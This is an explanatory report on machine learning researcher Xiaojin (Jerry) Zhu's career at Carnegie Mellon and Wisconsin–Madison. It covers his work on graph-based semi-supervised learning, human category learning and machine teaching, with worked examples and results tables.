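# Xiaojin (Jerry) Zhu: career and research from Carnegie Mellon to Wisconsin–Madison

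## Education, positions and honours

Xiaojin Zhu, who goes by Jerry, is a machine learning researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2005 and has taught computer science at Wisconsin ever since. His research has three main lines. The oldest is learning from partly labelled data. In the 2010s he studied which examples a teacher should pick so that a learner reaches the right answer from as few as possible. That led him to study how someone can manipulate a learner or a game by tampering with the data, and how to defend against it. Other researchers share his name, including one at Shanghai University, and some publication lists mix their papers with his, so his own list at UW–Madison is more reliable.

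In this report, a *learner* is an algorithm that turns training data into a model, or a person whom researchers represent as such an algorithm. The *training set* is the examples the learner works from. A *label* is the correct answer attached to an example, such as "spam" on an email. The *model* is the resulting rule, which predicts labels for new examples. In his doctoral thesis, *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs*, Zhu (2005) wrote a fully labelled training set as pairs (x1, y1), …, (xn, yn), where x is the features that describe an item and y is its label. The task is classification when y comes from a fixed list of classes and regression when y is a number.

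### Shanghai, IBM and Carnegie Mellon

Zhu studied computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he took a bachelor's degree in 1993 and a master's in 1996. He then worked at the IBM China Research Laboratory until 1998, according to *Xiaojin (Jerry) Zhu*, a profile from the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery, a research institute on the Madison campus. His other three degrees are from Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. UW–Madison's *Xiaojin (Jerry) Zhu, PhD* lists their subjects: Language and Information Technologies (master's, 2000), Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining (master's, 2002) and Language Technologies (doctorate, 2005). His training was therefore mostly in language research, apart from the 2002 degree, which he received in the year his research changed direction.

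Zhu's two advisers, Ronald (Roni) Rosenfeld and John Lafferty, co-chaired his thesis committee. In the acknowledgments, Zhu writes that Rosenfeld "brought me into the wonderful world of research" and helped him adjust to a different culture. He writes that Lafferty "guided me further into machine learning", and he admired Lafferty's mathematics and sharp thinking. He also thanks Zoubin Ghahramani, the third committee member, as a mentor and collaborator, and wishes Ghahramani could have spent more time in Pittsburgh. The fourth member was Tommi Jaakkola of MIT.

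The dates on the papers mostly fit this account. Rosenfeld is a co-author on most of what Zhu published between 1999 and 2001, and Lafferty first appears in 2003. Zhu wrote two technical reports in 2002, the first on what became the thesis topic, and Ghahramani is the only co-author on both. He may have played a larger part in the change of direction than his formal title of committee member suggests.

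### Early work on speech and language

The research with Rosenfeld was largely about language models in the older and narrower sense of the term. A language model assigns a probability to a string of words, and a speech recogniser uses it to choose between transcriptions that sound alike. The usual method breaks the sentence up with the chain rule of probability:

P(w1 … wn) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × … × P(wn | w1 … wn−1)

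A trigram model then shortens each history to the last two words. This takes little computation, but it misses anything that spans more than three words, so a sentence can look fine in every three-word window and still be nonsense.

Rosenfeld, Stanley Chen and Zhu set the chain rule aside in a 2001 journal article and gave the whole sentence a probability in one go, with an exponential model. In its standard form it is:

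P(s) = (1/Z) × P0(s) × exp(λ1 f1(s) + … + λk fk(s))

Here P0 is a simpler starting model, such as a trigram. Each f is a feature, which can be any property a program can compute from the sentence, even one that involves words far apart. Each λ is the weight on a feature, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

In 1999, Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld proposed a way to choose which features to use, and Zhu sums it up on his UW–Madison list. They ran a shallow parser, a program that finds phrases without working out the full grammar, over real text and text generated by a trigram model. Features that behaved differently in the two were worth adding, since they marked places where the trigram model got English wrong. For example, if the generated text lacked a verb more often, a feature for missing verbs would let the new model correct for it.

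In another 2001 paper, Zhu and Rosenfeld addressed the shortage of training data. Any fixed collection of text lacks most of the three-word sequences that people might say, so most of the counts behind a trigram model are zero. They sent word sequences to web search engines as phrase queries and estimated the probabilities from the number of hits, roughly by dividing the hits for "w1 w2 w3" by the hits for "w1 w2". This let them use the web as a training set far larger than any laboratory could have stored at the time.

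The third project was a universal speech interface, which Rosenfeld and Zhu described in 2000 with Stefanie Shriver, Arthur Toth, Kevin Lenzo and Alan Black. It aimed to give human speech to machines a common structure, which would make the speech easier to recognise. A follow-up paper a year later concluded that people might have to learn how to speak to machines. Users can now talk to speech systems more or less as they please. The project is still an early example of Zhu's work in which people are the learners, a subject he returned to many times.

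Two further papers from these years, written with Jie Yang and Alex Waibel, dealt more with images. One was about identifying the participants in a meeting from their faces, voices, colours and the direction of the sound, and the other was about finding hands of any colour in a picture.

Speech recognition first drew Zhu to the foundations of AI and to machine learning, according to UW–Madison's *Computer Sciences Faculty Jerry Zhu Guides UW-Madison’s RISE-AI Initiative*. The step may have been a natural one, because speech researchers had good reason to want learning methods that needed fewer labels. The first example in Zhu's thesis of labels that are hard to obtain is phonetic transcription, which can take an expert 400 times as long as the recording lasts.

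### Posts at Wisconsin

Zhu joined the Wisconsin faculty in 2005. His two later promotions are harder to date. UW–Madison's *Xiaojin Zhu*, an entry in the university's database of experts, lists him as an assistant professor alongside an award he won in 2010. UW–Madison's *Milestones* (2010), which lists the promotions for 2010–11, does not include him, so he received tenure in 2011–12 at the earliest. He had it by 2017 at the latest, because he later won an award open only to people at least seven years past their promotion to tenure. The WID profile narrows this range slightly, since it lists him as an associate professor and gives 2015 as the year he joined that institute.

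The range for Zhu's promotion to full professor is wider, from the WID profile to July 2024, when UW–Madison's *Faculty receive 2024-25 WARF Named Professorships, Kellett Fellowships, and Romnes Awards* (2024) calls him professor of computer science. A named professorship in 2016 suggests, but doesn't prove, that the promotion came early in that range.

The experts entry also lists him in electrical and computer engineering and in psychology. He has published with Timothy Rogers of the psychology department for well over a decade on how people learn categories.

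Zhu has taught courses ranging from the undergraduate introduction to AI, which he last taught in autumn 2023, to a graduate course on sequential decision making that consists largely of proofs. His UW–Madison course page also describes a graduate class on the statistics of text that would address questions such as how many bits there are in an English word and whether Shakespeare wrote a given book.

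### Honours

Zhu's own page at UW–Madison lists his awards from 2010 to 2025. The table adds a Google award from his WID profile and a 2024 modelling prize from his paper list.

| Year | Honour | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | National Science Foundation CAREER award | Research by early-career faculty |
| 2011 | ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper | Tracing which tools compiled a program |
| 2012 | Best Paper on Knowledge Discovery, ECML-PKDD | Estimating where and when events occur from social media |
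| 2012 | Student Choice Professor of the Year | Teaching |
| 2013 | ICML Classic Paper Prize | A 2003 paper on semi-supervised learning |
| 2013 | Google Faculty Research Award | Research |
| 2015 | AAAI / Computing Community Consortium "Blue Sky Ideas" prize | A paper on machine teaching |
| 2016 | Sheldon & Marianne Lubar Professorship | Named professorship at Wisconsin |
| 2017 | Vilas Faculty Mid-Career Investigator Award | Mid-career research at Wisconsin |
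| 2020 | Vilas Associate | Wisconsin faculty award |
| 2021 | Stephen C. Kleene Professorship | Named professorship at Wisconsin |
| 2024 | Kellett Mid-Career Award | Key research contributions after tenure |
| 2024 | Computational Modeling Prize for Higher-Level Cognition, CogSci | A model of how people learn from diverse opinions |
| 2025 | Vilas Distinguished Achievement Professor | His present title at Wisconsin |

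The prize-winning papers of 2011 and 2012 both fall outside the three lines of research Zhu is best known for. The first, written with Nathan Rosenblum and Barton Miller, appeared at a conference on software testing. When a compiler turns a programmer's source code into machine instructions, most evidence of how the program was built is lost. Zhu, Rosenblum and Miller showed how to identify the toolchain (the compiler and related tools) from the instructions alone.

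The 2011 paper grew out of several years' work. In 2007 Rosenblum, Zhu, Miller and Karen Hunt had worked on a more basic problem, finding where functions begin in a compiled program. Their model combined local patterns of instructions with the way control passes around the whole program. In another 2011 paper, Rosenblum, Zhu and Miller went further and tried to identify the programmer.

The 2012 prize went to *Socioscope*, by Jun-Ming Xu, Aniruddha Bhargava, Robert Nowak and Zhu. *Socioscope* uses noisy counts of posts about a kind of event to estimate its intensity function, which gives the true rate of the event at each place and time. Raw counts are misleading because more people post from cities than from the countryside, and more post by day than by night.

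In those years Zhu also studied social media posts about bullying with Xu, Amy Bellmore and others, and found that about 4 per cent of users delete theirs. With Shike Mei and others, he used posts on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site, to estimate air quality in places with no monitoring station.

The Kellett award pays $75,000 over five years, funded by income from licences on the university's inventions. Eleven people received it in 2024. In its announcement, UW–Madison described Zhu as working on "safeguarding Artificial Intelligence from running amok". His own page lists his interests as optimal teaching, sequential decision making and learning in game theory. This is the better description, because only part of his research is about protecting learners, and much of that part consists of working out how to attack them.

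### Professional service

Zhu has chaired two conferences, AISTATS, which covers AI and statistics, in 2017 and CogSci, the annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, in 2018. He has also been an area chair or senior area chair at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, in thirteen of the sixteen years from 2011 to 2026, overseeing the review of a batch of submissions. In 2025 and 2026 he co-chaired ICML's position paper track, which is for papers that argue for a view about the field rather than report new results.

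He has served as an action editor of the *Machine Learning Journal* and on the ISAT group, which advises DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, on information science and technology. In 2017 he helped organise a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany on machine learning and formal methods, which are used to prove properties of programs, and a workshop on teaching machines, robots and humans. He runs the Machine Learning Lunch Meetings at Wisconsin–Madison.

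### RISE-AI and the new college

Zhu has also been involved in the wider university's adoption of AI. In July 2023 he gave two campus talks on the subject, one of them at a symposium on teaching writing in the age of ChatGPT. Jennifer Mnookin, then chancellor, later launched the Wisconsin Research, Innovation, and Scholarly Excellence Initiative (RISE), which hires faculty across departments around a few large themes. AI was the first theme. Campus leaders chose Zhu as one of its "thought leaders", a liaison between the departments and the chancellor and provost.

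Zhu told UW–Madison, "We are a listening device," and said he wanted to hear what AI meant to everyone on campus. He thought many fields were asking good questions about how to use the current wave of AI to make progress of their own. At the time, he was on a hiring committee in the School of Music, helping to define a post that would combine music and AI. He also wanted administrators to make sure that new hires did not end up isolated. He said the sister programmes in sustainability and in immunology and healthy ageing need AI and are also "a great playground for advancing AI technology". In these remarks he talks almost entirely about opportunity and hardly mentions the dangers that he studies in much of his research.

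The university initially spoke of up to 50 new faculty posts for the programme. UW–Madison's *RISE-AI* now gives the planned number as 88, over three to five years and on top of regular hiring, though the number of people who have actually arrived may be well short of that. Zhu now sits on the executive committee of the programme's coordinating office, which UW–Madison's *RISE-AI Collaboration HQ* describes as running events, helping research teams win outside funding and supporting shared computing. Nowak, his co-author on *Socioscope*, is also on the committee.

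From 2019 Zhu's department, Computer Sciences, belonged to the School of Computer, Data & Information Sciences within the College of Letters & Science. On 1 July 2026 that school's three departments, Computer Sciences, Statistics and the Information School, became the College of Computing & Artificial Intelligence. According to UW–Madison's *The future is now* (2026), the college is Wisconsin's first new school or college in more than 40 years and has more than 100 faculty and roughly 5,000 students. Its founding dean is Remzi Arpaci-Dusseau, who had directed the former school.

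## Semi-supervised learning: the doctoral work and what followed

Semi-supervised learning is learning from a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. Zhu's thesis starts from the fact that labelled data is much harder to obtain. Transcribing speech word by word takes about ten times as long as the speech itself, and phonetic transcription takes much longer. Linguists spent several years drawing parse trees for a few thousand sentences, and crystallographers may need months to work out the structure of one protein. Unlabelled data is easy to collect by recording the radio, downloading web pages or leaving a surveillance camera running. Traditional classifiers can train only on labelled data, and Zhu wanted methods that could use both.

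### The methods that already existed

Unlabelled data is useful only if the distribution of the examples is related to their labels. The methods available when Zhu began differed mainly in what they assumed about that relationship.

The oldest approach is the mixture model, which assumes that each class produces a cloud of points with a known shape, usually Gaussian (bell-shaped). With enough unlabelled data, a program can find the clouds and then needs only one labelled example per cloud to identify its class. In self-training, a classifier learns from the labelled examples, guesses labels for the rest, adds its most confident guesses to the training set and repeats the process. This is easy to do with any classifier, but an early mistake can reinforce itself.

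Co-training reduces that danger by splitting the features into two sets and training a classifier on each. The two classifiers then label examples for each other. This works if either set is enough to classify the examples on its own and the two sets are independent within each class. A standard support vector machine places the boundary between classes in the widest possible gap. The transductive version includes the unlabelled points when measuring the gap, which keeps the boundary out of crowded regions.

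Avrim Blum and Shuchi Chawla's graph-cut method, from 2001, is the closest to Zhu's own work. They linked similar examples in a graph, giving more weight to links between more similar examples. They then divided the graph into a positive part and a negative part by cutting links with the smallest possible total weight. The method labels every point positive or negative with no measure of confidence, and several cuts can tie for best.

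### From a discrete model to label propagation

Zhu wrote his two technical reports of 2002 with Zoubin Ghahramani, who was based at University College London by the following year. One described the graph as a Boltzmann machine, a probability model in which each point is either 0 or 1 and linked points tend to agree. Zhu notes in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Selected Publications by Topic* that inference was difficult. They had to estimate the probabilities by long random simulation.

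The other report introduced label propagation, which spreads the known labels to unlabelled examples along the links of a similarity graph. For two classes, 0 and 1, it goes like this:

1. Give each pair of examples a weight, w_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / α²), which is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant α sets how quickly it falls.
2. Replace every point's value with the weighted average of its neighbours' values.
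3. Reset the labelled points to their known labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

The third step keeps the original labels from fading away, so the labelled points act as permanent sources. In the thesis, Zhu proved that the values always settle, and that the starting guesses for the unlabelled points don't affect the result, provided every connected piece of the graph contains at least one labelled point. He tried the method on two intertwined spirals with 2 labelled points and 184 unlabelled ones. Label propagation followed the spirals, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest labelled point, missed them entirely.

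### The harmonic solution

A year later, with Zhu's adviser John Lafferty as third author, the group worked out what this procedure computes. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, gave each point i a value f(i) and defined the energy of the whole assignment as:

E(f) = ½ Σ w_ij (f(i) − f(j))²

The sum runs over all pairs of points. A heavy link between two points with very different values adds a lot of energy, so low energy means that similar points have similar values. The known labels stay fixed at 0 or 1, and the other values are free to move until the energy is as small as possible. The result is a harmonic function, in which each unlabelled point's value is the weighted average of its neighbours' values. Label propagation arrives at the same answer by repetition, but one matrix calculation gives it directly:

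f_u = (D_uu − W_uu)⁻¹ W_ul f_l

Here f_l holds the known labels and f_u the values to find. W_uu contains the weights among unlabelled points and W_ul the weights between unlabelled and labelled ones. D_uu is a diagonal matrix of each unlabelled point's total link weight.

The new model made this possible with a small change to the Boltzmann machine, allowing any number instead of only 0 and 1. With more than two classes, finding the lowest-energy assignment in the discrete version is generally NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that always works. The continuous version has a unique best assignment, which can be computed with ordinary linear algebra. The "Gaussian fields" in the title are the probability distribution defined by the energy, a Gaussian whose mean is the harmonic function.

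There are two other ways to read the same numbers. In one, a particle starts at an unlabelled point i and moves along the links at random, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight, until it reaches a labelled point. f(i) is the probability that this point is labelled 1. Martin Szummer and Tommi Jaakkola, who later joined Zhu's thesis committee, had already used random walks for this problem, but their answer depended on the number of steps in the walk, which the user had to choose, while the harmonic solution doesn't require that choice.

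In the electrical interpretation, every link is a resistor, and links with larger weights conduct better. If the points labelled 1 are connected to a one-volt source and the points labelled 0 to the ground, f(i) is the voltage at i. The energy E(f) is the power the circuit loses as heat.

### A worked example

Take four points in a row: one labelled 1, then a, then b, then one labelled 0. If all three links have weight 1, the averaging rule gives two equations:

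a = (1 + b) / 2 and b = (a + 0) / 2

The solution is a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. A threshold of one half puts a in class 1 and b in class 0. Blum and Chawla's method has no single answer here, because cutting any one of the three links gives a minimum cut.

Now set the weights to 4, 4 and 1, so that the link between b and the point labelled 0 is the weak one:

a = (4 × 1 + 4 × b) / 8 and b = (4 × a + 1 × 0) / 5

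This gives a = 5/6 and b = 2/3. Both points are now in class 1, although neither of the given labels has changed and b is still next to the point labelled 0. The weak link is between b and that point, so the boundary has moved there. In the circuit, the three resistances are 1/4, 1/4 and 1, so two-thirds of the voltage drops across the last. On real data, the weak links are the sparse regions between clusters, which is how unlabelled points affect the result.

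### Digits, newsgroups and a webcam

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on scanned handwritten digits of 16 by 16 pixels, with weights based on the pixel-by-pixel difference between images. For telling "1" from "2", they used 1,100 images of each. The obvious rule, which assigns an image to class 1 if f is above one half, did badly because most values of f were close to 1, so most images ended up in the same class. Handwritten 1s vary much less than handwritten 2s, which makes their cluster tighter and its links heavier. More generally, they argued that the graph is often a poor estimate of the real structure and shouldn't be fully trusted.

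The ranking of the images was still informative, even though the cut-off was wrong. Class mass normalisation makes use of this. If a proportion q of the data should belong to class 1, point i goes into class 1 when:

q × f(i) / Σ f > (1 − q) × (1 − f(i)) / Σ (1 − f)

Both sums run over the unlabelled points. Suppose four points have f values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the classes should be equal in size. The plain threshold puts all four in class 1. The two sums are 3 and 1, so the new rule puts a point in class 1 only if f is above 0.75, which gives two points in each class.

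With 92 labelled images and 2,108 unlabelled ones, the plain threshold got 94.70 per cent right and class mass normalisation 97.25 per cent. The group then had the program adjust how much each of the 256 pixels counted towards similarity, choosing the weights that made its predictions most confident. The improved graph raised the figures to 98.02 and 98.56 per cent, closing most of the gap between the two rules. Class mass normalisation also helped on a harder test, which used 4,000 images of all ten digits in classes of very unequal size.

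The text experiments used three pairs of topics from online newsgroups: baseball (994 messages) and hockey (999), PCs (982) and Macs (961), and Microsoft Windows (958) and the same Mac messages. Each message had links to its ten nearest neighbours by vocabulary. The harmonic method clearly beat both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a voted perceptron, a standard classifier trained only on the labelled messages. Normalising the classes mattered less here. The method probably did well because people quote each other, so a chain of quotations connects the first and last messages of a long thread even though they may share few words. These quotations are a real feature of the data, but they also made the graph unusually good.

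Zhu's thesis extended this work to more datasets and a stronger baseline, the support vector machine. On the "1" against "2" task, he compared six graphs built from the same images, and their accuracies differed widely. Graphs that linked each image only to its nearest neighbours did better than graphs that linked everything, probably because many weak links between classes add up. On odd against even digits, none of the graphs he showed beat the support vector machine. The graph methods' advantage also shrank as the number of labels grew. Zhu acknowledged that some of the largest gains from class mass normalisation came at the smallest training sizes, where the sampling happened to guarantee one example per class and the true classes happened to be about equal in size.

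One dataset came from the FreeFoodCam, a webcam that showed Carnegie Mellon students whether there was leftover pizza in the lounge. Zhu and six colleagues, including Blum and Lafferty, used 5,254 of its images, taken over four months, to identify ten people. The labels came only from the first day each person appeared. About a third of the images showed no face, people changed their clothes and hair, and one grew a beard. The graph joined images taken within two seconds of each other, images with similar clothing colours within half a day, and images with similar faces over longer periods. Zhu called designing a graph "more of an art than science" and thought a good one had to contain this kind of knowledge.

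Another practical limit of the harmonic solution is that it gives values only to points already in the graph. In 2005 Zhu and Lafferty handled new examples and large datasets by first fitting a mixture model, then using its components as the graph's nodes instead of individual examples. An earlier extension with Ghahramani let the program select which points to have labeled. It chose the point whose label would most reduce the expected error, which is often not the point with the most uncertain label.

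### A rejected paper and its later standing

The 2003 paper appeared at ICML after NIPS (now NeurIPS), the other leading machine learning conference, had rejected an earlier version. Ten years later it won ICML's Classic Paper Prize, by which time it had over 1,400 citations. Martin Zinkevich's paper on online convex programming also won that year, according to ICML's *Awards*. Ghahramani, who was then chairing NIPS and about to send out some 1,000 rejections, told the University of Cambridge that the moral for young researchers might be "not to take rejection to heart".

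In its announcement, the university called graph-based learning a standard way to combine labelled and unlabelled data. That is no longer true for text and images, where the usual approach in 2026 is pretraining. A large neural network first learns from huge amounts of unlabelled data, for instance by predicting the next word, and then needs few labelled examples for a particular task. Zhu's argument about the cost of labels has held up better than his technique. Graph methods remain useful when the data is already a network, such as papers that cite each other, and for spreading a few labels, with little computation, over examples that a neural network has already arranged by similarity. Graph neural networks also combine information from neighbouring points, but they learn how to do so from data.

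### When unlabelled data helps

At Wisconsin, Zhu turned his thesis's review chapter into an online survey and kept updating it. The December 2007 version of *Semi-Supervised Learning Literature Survey* (Zhu, 2007) is surprisingly sceptical for a guide to its author's own field. Papers on the subject tend to open by saying that labels are expensive and unlabelled data is plentiful. Zhu warned readers not to take for granted that semi-supervised learning therefore helps, because the effort saved on labelling goes into designing good features and similarity measures.

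Unlabelled data can also make a classifier worse. If two classes form heavily overlapping Gaussian clouds, the best boundary runs through the densest region, where transductive support vector machines and most distance-based graphs avoid putting it. A mixture model would solve this problem easily, but it fails on some other data. Zhu therefore recommended choosing a method by its assumptions: mixture models for well-clustered classes, co-training for features that split naturally in two, and graphs for data where similar points tend to share a class. He considered it an open question how to detect a bad match in advance, and suspected that publication bias explained why the literature contained few failures.

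Zhu's 2008 paper with Aarti Singh and Robert Nowak made part of this precise. Singh, Nowak and Zhu, in *Unlabeled data*, assumed that the data comes from several groups and that the quantity to predict varies smoothly within each group but may jump between them. The difficulty depends on the margin, which is the width of the gap between groups, or of their overlap. A learner with n labelled examples in d dimensions has points roughly n^(−1/d) apart, and m unlabelled examples are roughly m^(−1/d) apart. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are:

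| Margin between the groups | Error with labels only | Error with unlabelled data too | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap wider than n^(−1/d) | n^(−2α/(2α+d)) | n^(−2α/(2α+d)) | No |
| Gap between m^(−1/d) and n^(−1/d) | n^(−1/d) | n^(−2α/(2α+d)) | Yes |
| Gap or overlap narrower than m^(−1/d) | n^(−1/d) | n^(−1/d) | No |
| Overlap wider than m^(−1/d) | n^(−1/d) | n^(−2α/(2α+d)) | Yes |

The number α measures how smooth the target is. When the gap is wide, the learner can find the groups from the labelled points alone. When it is very narrow, the learner can't find them even with the unlabelled points. At widths in between, the unlabelled points show where one group ends, so the learner avoids averaging across the edge. A large overlap helps in a similar way because the density of points jumps where the overlap begins.

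The improvement can require a lot of unlabelled data. With 100 labelled examples, two dimensions and α = 2, the error falls from about 0.1 to about 0.05 on this scale, but the table assumes many more than n^(2d) unlabelled examples, or 100 million in this case.

Ben-David and colleagues (2008) were more pessimistic. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, they proved that for some basic kinds of classifier on a line, even perfect knowledge of a smooth distribution of unlabelled data reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as two. They conjectured that the same holds generally. The two results are compatible, because Singh, Nowak and Zhu assume a connection between the groups and the labels, and the proof by Ben-David and colleagues does not. But Ben-David and colleagues also found that common methods could predict badly even when each class formed a single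 cluster, so a favourable theorem about one semi-supervised learner does not guarantee that another will work well.

Andrew Goldberg, Zhu's student from 2005 to 2010, worked on several of the practical problems. Goldberg and Zhu built a graph of film reviews to predict ratings from few labelled ones. With Stephen Wright, they added links between examples that should have different labels. In 2009 they found that cross-validation, which tests a method on labelled examples held back from training, is a useful guide to accuracy with as few as ten labelled items. This at least partly answers the survey's question about bad matches. The same year they published a textbook, *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, short enough for advanced undergraduates. According to Goldberg's page at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, he then became senior scientist at Arcode, a start-up near Washington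 that was trying to make email easier to use.

David Andrzejewski also finished his doctorate under Zhu in 2010. He worked on topic models, which find recurring themes in a collection of documents from the words that occur together. He and Zhu developed ways for an expert to steer these models, first by stating that two words must or must not share a topic and later with rules written in formal logic. They also applied topic models to records of running programs, where a "topic" can correspond to a software bug.

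### People as semi-supervised learners

With Timothy Rogers and Charles Kalish, Zhu studied the psychological question of whether people learn from unlabelled examples as well as labelled ones. A child, for instance, hears the word "dog" a few times but sees many more dogs that no one names. In *HAMLET*, a set of slides from 2009, Zhu described their experiment as the first quantitative study of how people use labelled and unlabelled data together.

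In *Humans Perform Semi-Supervised Classification Too* (2007), Zhu, Rogers and colleagues showed participants one or two labelled examples, followed by a long series of unlabelled ones, and looked at where they drew the line between the classes. If people learn only from labels, the unlabelled series should make no difference. A mixture model predicts that the line will move towards the gap between the two clusters in that series. The study found that people did use the unlabelled examples and that the mixture model described this well, though their behaviour departed from the model in other respects.

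Later experiments tested whether people can follow a curved cluster, as label propagation does, and found limits. Bryan Gibson, another of Zhu's students, worked on this question with the group. The experiments used the "two moons" pattern, a pair of interlocking crescents that no straight line separates. *Humans Learn Using Manifolds, Reluctantly* (Rogers, Kalish and colleagues, 2010) reported that people strongly preferred a simple straight boundary along one feature. They overcame this preference when they had four labelled points and a hint about the graph, but two labelled points weren't enough.

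Studies elsewhere also gave conflicting results, and some found that unlabelled examples had no effect. Time pressure may explain part of the disagreement. In another 2010 paper, on sorting items that vary in two features, Rogers, Kalish and colleagues found the effect only when people had to answer quickly. So the 2007 result looks sound, but it probably describes what people do under certain conditions more than how they learn categories in general.

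In such experiments, two people with identical training may classify the same test item differently depending on which other items are in the test, because the test items are also unlabelled examples that people go on learning from. Zhu, Gibson and their co-authors explained this in 2010 by extending three standard psychological models of categorisation to learn from unlabelled items as they arrive.

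Gibson, Rogers and Zhu also turned co-training into instructions for two people. Each person saw half of the features, and the two could exchange only labels. According to Zhu's UW–Madison list, these pairs learned curved boundaries that people working alone and pairs who shared everything found hard to learn. Gibson was first author of the group's 2013 review of human semi-supervised learning and of a 2015 study of why unlabelled examples shift categories people have already learned.

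## Machine teaching: choosing the best training data for a known learner

Machine teaching reverses the usual machine learning problem of finding a model from training data. The teacher knows the learner and the target model, and looks for a training set, often the smallest, that makes the learner arrive at that model.

Zhu came to this question through his experiments on people. His CAREER project, described in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Using Machine Learning to Understand and Enhance Human Learning Capacity*, used learning theory meant for computers to predict and influence how people learn. In 2008 he, Rui Castro, Nowak, Rogers and others had found that people did better when they chose which items to ask about than when they received random labelled examples. The study left open how much more people could gain if someone who already knew the answer chose their examples.

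A teacher who already has the model still needs a training set when there is no way to give the learner the model directly. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can tell igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rocks apart but can't put that rule into a student's head. The geologist can only choose which rocks to show. Someone who wants to corrupt a spam filter by sending it emails can also influence the learner only through the data, so the same mathematics describes attacks.

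### Two examples instead of a hundred

Suppose every item is a number between 0 and 1. Items below some threshold are negative and the rest are positive. The learner picks any threshold that fits the examples it has seen, and the goal is for that threshold to be within 0.01 of the true one.

Random examples show only that the threshold lies between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. With n examples, that gap is about 1/n wide, so the learner needs on the order of 100 examples. A learner that requests labels can do a binary search, halving the interval with each label. After seven labels, the interval is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008. A teacher who knows the threshold can use just two examples, a negative one 0.005 below it and a positive one 0.005 above it.

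Zhu and colleagues work the same example for an error of 0.001:

| Who picks the examples | Error of 0.01 | Error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| The learner | about 7 | about 10 |
| The teacher | 2 | 2 |

The theory behind the last row is older than Zhu's work. Ayumi Shinohara and Satoru Miyano studied the problem in 1991, and Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns developed the theory of teaching dimension in a 1995 article. The teaching dimension is the number of examples a teacher needs to teach a learner the hardest target model. In their theory, the learner keeps every model that fits the examples so far, and teaching succeeds when only the target is left.

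For instance, if the items are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, there are eleven possible thresholds, from 1 to 11. To teach a threshold of 9, the teacher shows that 8 is negative and 9 is positive, which rules out the other ten. Thresholds of 1 and 11 need only one example each. No threshold needs more than two, so the teaching dimension is 2.

### How people teach a threshold

According to teaching dimension theory, a teacher should show the two examples closest to the boundary. Curriculum learning is a rival idea in which the teacher starts with easy cases, here the ones at the two ends, and moves to hard ones. In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu studied how people actually teach.

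They asked 31 people to teach a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photos of objects along a ruler, with a building fixed at one end and a toothbrush at the other, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each card. They then held up cards for the robot, using as few as they felt necessary. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and did not learn, so that every participant had the same experience.

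Twenty participants started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with something else. On average they used about eight cards. Nobody started near the boundary or used the boundary strategy. This result is clearer than Khan and colleagues' conclusion that people follow curriculum learning, which slightly overstates their data. By their own count, 14 people worked inwards from the extremes, but another 14 went along the ruler from one end towards the other, and three showed only graspable objects.

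Their explanation is that real objects have many features, and a learner may not know which one matters. Suppose the positive example is at a and the negative one at b on the feature that matters, where the true threshold is ½. Let c be the total difference between the two examples on all the irrelevant features. If the learner picks at random among the single-feature rules that fit both examples, its expected error is:

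R = [(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

With three irrelevant features, c is about 1 on average. Two examples at the boundary then give an error of 50 per cent, no better than guessing, because they differ only in irrelevant features. The two extremes give 37.5 per cent. With no irrelevant features, the boundary pair does better, with an error of almost zero compared with 25 per cent for the extremes. The participants' instinct may therefore have been sensible for an ordinary learner. However, Khan and colleagues developed this explanation after seeing the results, and it assumes that people expect a robot to attend to one feature at a time.

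When the learner is a simple program, people can teach it better with help. Zhu and colleagues point out that the program can describe a good training set without knowing the target. For instance, it can show its user that teaching a threshold of 0.3 takes a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31. In 2016 Jina Suh, Zhu and Saleema Amershi found that combining a person's choice of examples with the program's own questions worked far better than the questions alone.

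### The general problem

Zhu's next step was to write teaching as an optimisation problem that covers many kinds of learner. In 2013 Zhu, in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, proposed choosing the training set that minimises the learner's remaining error plus the teacher's effort. A common version is:

minimise ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η|D| over all training sets D, where θ̂ = A(D)

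Here θ* is the target model, A is the learner's algorithm and θ̂ is the model it learns from D. |D| is the number of examples and η is the penalty for each one. If the teacher must reach the target exactly and counts only the examples, the answer is the number in Goldman and Kearns's theory. Zhu's version also allows for noisy data, infinitely many possible models, approximate success and examples with different penalties. The problem is hard to solve because the teacher has to work out what the learner would learn from each candidate training set, and even simple cases are NP-hard.

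The best training set often differs from a representative sample. In one of Zhu's examples, the learner must be taught that three outcomes have probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 per cent. The learner is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a belief and updates it by the rules of probability. Its initial belief is roughly what it would be if it had already seen the outcomes 6, 3 and 1 times, so it favours the first outcome, which is actually the rarest. With no penalty for using more examples, the program that selects the training data outweighs this belief with 317, 965 and 1,933 examples of the three outcomes. With a penalty of 0.3 per example, it selects only ten: none of the first outcome, two of the second and eight of the third.

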